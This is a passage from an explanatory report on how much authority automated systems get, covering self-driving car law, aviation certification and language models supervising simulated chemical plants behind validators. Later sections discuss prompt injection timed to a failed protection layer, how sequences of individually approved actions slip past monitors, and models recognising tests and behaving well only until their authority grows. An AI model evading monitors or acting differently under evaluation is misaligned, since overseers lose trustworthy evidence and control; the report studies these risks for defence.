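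Under this regulation, a system that reaches the edge of its conditions prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, and then brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres during those ten seconds and another 160 while braking. Judging by Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, many drivers can resume control in that time, and the rule requires the car to stop for those who don't.

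Regulation 157 has no rules for a car without a driver. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to its parent body, which planned to vote in June. New UN regulations take effect only after a six-month objection period, so this one could not apply before 2027. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to present a safety case, let authorities audit how it manages safety, pass tests on tracks and roads, and report on its vehicles afterwards. UN negotiators wrote a parallel version for countries such as the United States that don't approve vehicles in advance.

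Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The government must also set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than that of the average driver. Each authorisation names the places and circumstances where the vehicle may drive itself, and a company that is responsible for how it drives. The government can later change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

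Most of this was not yet in operation in 2026. The government aims to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, it brought forward a separate permit scheme for small driverless taxi and bus services, with pilot projects to start from spring 2026.

### Self-certification, permits and recalls

The United States does not generally require cars to be approved before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. None of these standards covers how well software drives, so a company can certify a robotaxi that has a steering wheel and pedals without showing that it can handle a junction. A robotaxi without those controls may need an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

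U.S. states decide who may drive, and their rules differ widely. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, and a second agency must agree before a company carries paying passengers. Texas required no permit for driverless cars until it passed a law in 2025.

Federal regulators mostly act after cars are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall. For a robotaxi, a recall is usually a software update.

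The clearest withdrawal of authority so far followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

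California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of withholding information about the second movement. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service at the end of 2024.

Pulling over is the standard example of a safe fallback, but here it seriously injured someone because the software had the wrong information about her location. A fallback therefore needs its own safety check before it begins. The case also shows how much the American approach relies on honest reporting, since an authority that hasn't tested a car in advance learns about its faults largely from the company that made it. Britain's Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information about a self-driving vehicle from regulators, or to give them false or misleading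 safety information.

A more recent recall did not change what a company's cars were allowed to do without a driver. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. It had already updated the software in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused.

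The district's request would have narrowed the operational design domain for a few hours a day until the company had shown that the repair worked. That seems a proportionate response to a fault that endangers children, and it would have burdened Waymo much less than a full suspension. But the district had no power to impose the restriction, and a recall doesn't automatically impose one. Regulators need to be able to reduce a system's authority in the relevant conditions as well as remove it entirely.

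Under either legal route, regulators cannot measure the rarest failures in advance. Requiring approval before use can catch a system that has no plan for a blocked sensor, but it delays good systems as well as bad ones. The American approach let Waymo build the record that now suggests its cars are much safer than human drivers, but it exposed people to the cars before anyone had that evidence. California's staged permits, which come closest to granting limited authority, have some of the benefits of both.

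### Who is responsible when nobody is driving

On a conventional flight, the pilot in command has the final say over the aircraft and is responsible for its safe operation, though the airline and the manufacturer also have duties. The FAA's roadmap says that when automation takes over something the pilot used to do, responsibility shifts to the system's designer, and that AI may have control authority over a function "but is not accountable for anything". The FAA also won't call an AI system a copilot, because pilots might expect it to fail as a person does.

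That settles who has to make the system meet its requirements, but not who is responsible for a particular decision in flight if the system meets them and someone still gets hurt. EASA's conference paper lists the second question among those authorities should ask about advanced automation, but doesn't answer it.

Road law has had to give answers, because the cars are already in use:

| Place | Who is responsible for the driving |
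|---|---|
| Britain, person in the driving seat | The company named in the authorisation while the system drives, and the person after a request to take over and a period to respond |
| Britain, nobody in charge on board | The same company for the driving, and a licensed operator for overseeing the journey |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | The manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper have separate duties, and a human "technical supervisor" must be available remotely |
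| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator under traffic law |

Traffic law can still be hard to apply to driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice that its car broke the law.

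Compensating victims is easier than assigning blame. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car pays first and can then claim against whoever caused the crash. On international flights, the airline owes compensation for a passenger's death, up to a fixed amount, without anyone having to prove fault. Both rules would work the same way with no person flying or driving. They get money to victims quickly, but don't by themselves make the company responsible fix the fault.

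Britain's approach is the best of these for safety, because it names in advance one company that knows the software and can change it. Its weak point is the handover to the driver, because a company that could end its responsibility merely by sounding an alert would have a reason to alert early and often. The law therefore has to specify how much warning the company must give, and the evidence on takeover times suggests that a few seconds is not enough.

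### What certification leaves undecided

In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that aviation is learning to certify intelligent machines but hasn't decided how much authority to give them. Yi imagines an air taxi over a crowded city. A thunderstorm blocks its route, its communications are deteriorating, and another aircraft has entered the same corridor. The onboard AI, a remote operator and air traffic control could each decide what the air taxi does next.

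A certificate could show that the AI calculates routes correctly, but not which of the three should decide. Certifying each part separately doesn't settle that either, as the Überlingen collision showed.

Yi proposes that regulators examine five things:

- authority, or whether the system may make this decision
- assurance, the evidence that it performs well in its domain
- auditability, whether investigators can reconstruct what happened
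- adaptability, whether the permission still holds after conditions or software change
- answerability, or who must explain and correct the result

The argument is somewhat unfair to certification, because an approval usually does state an intended function and its limits. Regulation 157, for example, specifies the roads, the speed and the warning a driver gets. Yi is more convincing on choices between risks to different people. Suppose the air taxi can reach a landing pad by flying low over a stadium, or fly around it and land with almost no battery left. The first route puts more risk on the crowd and the second on the passengers. Better testing can improve the estimates of both risks, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them. If regulators leave that decision out of the approval, the manufacturer will make it when it writes the software.

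Yi suggests settling in advance which decisions the machine may make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency subject to later review. For the air taxi, regulators could let it move up to 500 metres sideways within its corridor without asking, require a controller's approval to enter another corridor, and allow it to land at any listed emergency site if it loses contact for 30 seconds. Regulators would also have to rank those sites and set the lowest battery level at which the aircraft may still wait for a controller's answer.

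## Do these limits hold when a general-purpose AI model runs industrial equipment?

Regulators can list an air taxi's permitted decisions in advance because it has one job, but a general-purpose AI model can have many. The same model might explain an alarm to a technician and later change a reactor's temperature, and its developer may not have planned for either use. One of the best-known AI systems for controlling industrial equipment had only one job.

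### Cooling a data centre

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. Operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discards any action it has low confidence in, then picks the one that uses the least energy while satisfying constraints the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them. If the AI violates a constraint, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.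 Operators can also return to rule-based automation at any time.

Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. DeepMind had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some of the possible savings.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a related DeepMind system later achieved smaller savings at two other sites, about 9% and 13%. Gao left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial plants. Researchers have since tried language models in the same role. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a small model trained on synthetic data to control a nuclear reactor, though only in a simulator.

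### What a general-purpose model changes

The cooling system had a fixed set of inputs, one quantity to minimise and a conventional controller ready to take over. Foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses, differ from it in several ways, and each difference weakens an assumption behind the limits engineers put on controllers.

A multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, might read maintenance notes, alarm messages and photographs of a gauge. Nobody can list all the combinations of these inputs, so testers can't show that they have covered the approved conditions. A fixed cap on a command still works, because it applies whatever the model's reason for the command. A monitor is less dependable if it relies on the model's own description of the photograph, because its errors then depend on the AI it is supposed to check. The model's training doesn't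 help either. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) points out that training usually rewards likely outputs and doesn't build in hard constraints such as a collision margin.

A language model can also issue different commands for the same readings, because suppliers usually build in some randomness. Passing a test once therefore proves little. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, had a language model choose targets for a simulated distillation column. In one scenario, the model went badly wrong in six of ten runs. At that rate, a single test run would have a 40% chance of missing the fault.

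Language models can take seconds or minutes to respond, so engineers generally let them choose targets and leave conventional controllers to operate the valves. Rosenthal's model chose new targets every five minutes. This delay strains the assumption that the main controller can react to trouble before the plant reaches a limit. The systems beneath a slow model have to keep the plant safe on their own until its next decision.

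Suppliers replace their models often, and Rosenthal warns that commercial services can withdraw a version or change it without notice. He used a model with published weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) partly to avoid this. But when he asked the hosting company to switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the company's software left it on. Test results apply only to the version tested and the settings actually in force during the test. Even with a well-designed monitor, engineers would have to re-estimate how often each new version will need the backup.

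Attackers can also give a language model instructions, for example by hiding them in a document it reads (prompt injection). Multiplying the failure rates of independent protection layers can then underestimate how often accidents happen, because an attacker can choose a moment when one layer is already down. In the earlier reactor example, the shutdown system failed one time in 200. If attacks come only when it is down, accidents from this cause are 200 times as frequent as calculated.

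Filters reduce this risk but don't remove it. RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots that run on language models, cut the rate of unsafe execution from 92% to below 2.5% (cited in Barak Or, *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, 2026). If each attempt independently has a 2.5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 28 attempts.

Finally, a model may have information about its own limits and use it to plan. This can be helpful because the model can avoid proposals that the monitor would reject. But it also makes a low rejection rate weaker evidence that the plans are safe, and good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

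### The model proposes and a monitor decides

Several groups have responded by treating a model's permissions separately from its capabilities. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for applying the Simplex architecture and shields to foundation models, but does not present a tested system. The model would propose actions and would keep control only while the conditions for trusting it hold. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that current foundation-model systems typically lack a certified operating region and a verified fallback with precise rules for switching to it.

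In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) place the limit inside the controller. A large network interprets the scene and the task, then sends a short numerical summary to a small safety network. The small network also gets readings from dedicated safety sensors, and it alone produces the final action. It is small enough for existing tools to verify. Nobody can verify the large network, but the values in its summary are bounded, so a proof can in principle cover every value the small network might receive from it. The team tested the design on simulated robots in three settings.

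In chemical engineering, *From Detection to Action* (2026) has language models write recovery plans for plant faults. Fixed checks compare each plan with the plant's interlocks and operating limits, and the system switches to a fallback if no plan passes. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests models with a similar setup, in which a model suggests an action and an independent program decides whether the action is admissible and, if not, explains the first check the action failed.

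The most informative test so far is in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026). Alhazmi, who works at the chemicals company SABIC, used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which engineers have compared control methods since the 1990s. The plant's reactor is unstable without control, and recycled gas links the vessels, so a change in one affects the others hours later.

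Conventional control loops adjusted the valves every 36 seconds. A language model supervised these loops but couldn't move a valve directly. It acted when an alarm sounded or two hours had passed, at most 12 times in 48 hours. It could change nine setpoints, switch on advanced control features that engineers had already designed, run one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing.

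A validator first checked each proposal against fixed limits on its size and timing. For changes to setpoints and control features, it then simulated six hours of operation with and without the change. It rejected any change that would cause a trip, make one happen sooner, or take pressure or temperature too close to its limit. The simulation started from the plant's exact state and included the coming disturbances, which is information no real plant has. Poor forecasts therefore can't explain any remaining failures.

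Each supervisor faced 13 scenarios three times. In 15 of the 39 runs, the right response was to do nothing:

| Supervisor | Runs without a trip, of 39 | Needless interventions, of 15 | Average production, m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with advanced features off | 24 | 0 | 754 |
| None, with advanced features on | 39 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Script of nine rules | 39 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 9 | 999 |
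| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 1,058 |

The models prevented nearly all the trips that happened with the advanced features off, but so did the nine-rule script. With everything switched on, the conventional controls kept production higher than any model did and never intervened needlessly, though engineers had tuned them for this particular plant. A model might be more useful where some of the advanced features are out of service, which Alhazmi describes as common. Even 39 runs without a trip are consistent with a trip rate of almost 8%, by the 3/*n* rule, and these runs only repeat 13 scenarios.

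The models did much better than the script at explaining what had gone wrong. Sonnet 5 at high effort ended with a correct diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 for the script. But Sonnet 5's first diagnosis was right in only 10 runs, so an operator who acted on it would usually have been misled.

How engineers presented the readings also affected what a model could detect. In one scenario, the plant had to make a different mix of products, but Sonnet 5 did nothing, and the mix stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the gap between the target and actual mix to the plant summary given to the model, the error fell to 0.2 points.

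The validator made no visible difference to Sonnet 5 at high effort. The simulation check never rejected a proposal in 468 decisions, and there were still 39 runs without a trip when the whole validator was switched off. This may be because the model could run the same simulation before it proposed anything. But an error in that simulation would cause mistakes in both the model's proposals and the validator's checks.

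### Silent failures

Alhazmi's models caused three trips in 156 runs, and the validator had approved every action they carried out. In one of the runs that tripped, the plant's feed was varying randomly, which the conventional loops could handle alone. GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once and took five actions between hours 4 and 9.6. Together, the actions set off a slow surge between the vessels, which drained one vessel and tripped the plant at hour 16.5. None of the forecasts for these actions reached the trip, since even the one for the last action ended almost an hour before it.

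Rosenthal's gate had a similar weakness. It copied the simulated column, ran the copy forward 30 minutes under the proposed targets and checked nine constraints. In the six bad runs without the gate, the model had begun to propose the column's current, slightly drifted purity as the new target, so the target drifted too. With the gate in place, each early proposal was safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate let it through. The gate began blocking proposals only when the column was close to a limit. It then substituted the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted, and in one case it rejected the model's attempt to return to the correct target.

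The gate still reduced the damage, cutting the total error near the worst case from 11.5 to 0.77. A one-line change to the model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs, but nobody can count on finding the right line before an accident.

Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 happened because the purity target was set exactly at a safety limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. These interventions had nothing to do with drift. In one set of operating conditions, the gate ended all 50 runs at the first decision. Leaving a small margin between the target and the limit would have avoided this.

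A wrong picture of the world can also make an unsafe command look valid. Barak Or, who runs the company STATE16, calls it a silent failure when a system authorises an action that is unsafe in the true state of the world, or that it lacks the evidence to judge. The software keeps running and reports no error. In his example, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 m/s, reacts in 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. The distance it needs to stop is

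1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

A pallet blocks part of the robot's view, so its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, but an out-of-date map shows the aisle as empty. A filter for harmful instructions passes "move to the target pallet" because the request contains nothing harmful, and the motor controller accepts the requested speed because it relies on the map. The robot has no check on whether the map is recent and complete enough to act on.

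Under Or's definition, an action can count as a failure even when no harm follows. That is reasonable, because harm may have been avoided only by luck, but counting such failures requires a rule for how much evidence is enough.

Better sensors wouldn't have prevented the trips in the chemical plant, because the validator already had perfect information. Alhazmi suggests checking sequences of actions and blocking the model's actions whenever the plant is forecast to stay within bounds without them. With a cautious version of that block, the system in a small pilot ran without handing over to an operator 41% of the time, down from 100%.

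Alhazmi's validator checked only whether an action would cause trouble within six hours. A Simplex monitor would apply a stricter test by checking whether a backup could still rescue the plant after the action. But engineers would first have to calculate the safe set of a plant that takes 50 numbers to describe.

### Official guidance

Government advice is more cautious than most of these experiments. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment works. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they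 may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

CISA observes that plants typically use predictive machine learning close to the equipment, and language models in the business offices, working on exported data. It advises companies to:

- ask first whether an established technology would do the job
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
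- send data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection into the plant

The first recommendation fits Alhazmi's results, in which well-tuned conventional controls did best. The second recommendation is less convincing as a general safeguard. The agencies justify it partly by AI's slow responses, but waiting for a person's approval adds more delay. Approval suits a change of target that can wait ten minutes. For faster decisions, the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

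On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from five countries followed this with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which covers AI agents in general. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists among the risks that an agent with too many permissions makes a single security breach more damaging. The earlier principles remain the more specific advice for industrial plants.

Nuclear regulators have described levels of autonomy but haven't settled which ones a reactor may use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out a tentative scale in its 2023 strategic plan for AI. At level 1, AI helps a person decide, and at level 2 it plays a larger part in the decision. At level 3 it decides under a person's supervision, and at level 4 it operates without human intervention. Like other such scales, it doesn't specify what the AI may change or by how much.

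In September 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. A month later, the NRC reported that a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides had found them generally sufficient, though some areas needed clarification. That was still its stated position in November 2026, and by then it had begun calling the technology "super intelligence". Its current project with France and Germany is about using AI to analyse written reports of plant events, while experts still make the judgements.

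Some of the areas that need clarification involve rules written for plants with people present. For example, according to the trade magazine NEI Magazine, some guides explain how to keep a control room's air breathable during an accident. If AI ran the plant and the room were empty, the guides might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead.

### Do the model's aims matter?

Some engineers argue that hard physical limits make a controller's motives irrelevant, because an overspeed trip works the same way whoever gives the commands. Wan and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, supports this view because its guarantee covers even the worst possible AI.

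Others reply that a capable planner can do harm without breaking a limit, because limits protect only the quantities that somebody thought to list. A system with wide authority could withhold a service that people need, wear out equipment, or combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence. GLM-5.2 did the last of these with no sign of intending it, and a system that was trying to cause harm could presumably do so more reliably.

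An approved decision can also become unacceptable when conditions change. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) describe telephone networks in which one AI program raises capacity while another saves energy. Each decision may be acceptable when the network's checks approve it, but either can undermine the conditions the other depended on. They suggest recording those conditions with each decision and rechecking the decision when they change.

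The theorem is consistent with this second view, because it assumes the designers have defined safety correctly and the AI has no other route to the equipment. For a boiler, a short list of pressures, temperatures and water levels covers almost every way it could explode, so the controller's aims hardly affect that risk. No such list exists for a model that schedules maintenance, writes control software and sends messages to staff, so companies would have to rely partly on tests of how the model behaves.

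Such tests are less informative if the model can recognise them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then, so the cars passed while emitting far more on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a trained model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This result shows that models can detect tests, not that they behave differently in them.

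Shadow operation makes a test harder to recognise because the readings come from the real plant. But the plant doesn't respond to the model's commands, and a capable model could notice. Giving the model real but very limited authority removes that clue, and the limits can protect the plant while engineers observe the model. The model could still behave well only until its authority grows, so each increase needs limits that would keep any harm tolerable even if the earlier good behaviour didn't predict later behaviour.

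### Guaranteed safety and the gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring a quantitative safety guarantee before an AI system may act. This guarantee depends on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes. A verifier must then produce a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

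Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. The programme aims to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that helps people build the world model and the proofs, and allows another AI to act only within the proven limits. People wouldn't need to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, conventional program can check the proof. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend the same division of work, in which foundation models suggest proofs and specifications and independent tools decide whether to accept them.

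The guarantee applies to the world model, so the risk in the real plant is at most about

*ε* + *δ*

where *ε* is the proven limit on the chance of harm and *δ* the chance that the plant departs from the model in a way that matters. Suppose the proof limits harm to one in a million a year, and engineers are 99% sure that the model is adequate. The combined limit is then about 1%, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the model. A proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it.

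Andrew Dickson's main argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can obtain models and measurements of the physical world good enough to support strong guarantees against the most important threats, such as those involving biology.

Supporters can answer that a world model can be imperfect as long as it is cautious, because engineers can design for the worst case. Sensors can also check the model's predictions during operation and hand control to a backup when the predictions fail, which lowers *δ* if the check comes early enough. This approach works for known quantities with known ranges, but it doesn't help with an effect that the model leaves out.

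By 2026, the proposal had produced more tools than working gatekeepers. In late 2025, ARIA shifted the programme from developing specialised AI towards the mathematical tools for models and proofs. *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey published in September 2026, lists existing safety filters, verified neural networks and runtime checks. It identifies the main unsolved problem as combining them into one architecture that includes a language model and has an end-to-end formal guarantee.

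A chemical plant is a more promising place to try this than a city or a hospital. Engineers already have a detailed model of the Tennessee Eastman process, and its specification includes keeping the reactor below 175 °C and 3,000 kPa and the vessels neither too full nor too empty. A gatekeeper would have to prove that the conventional controls could recover from every permitted sequence of setpoint changes. If it could prove this for only three of the nine setpoints, the language model could adjust those three, and operators would keep control of the other six.
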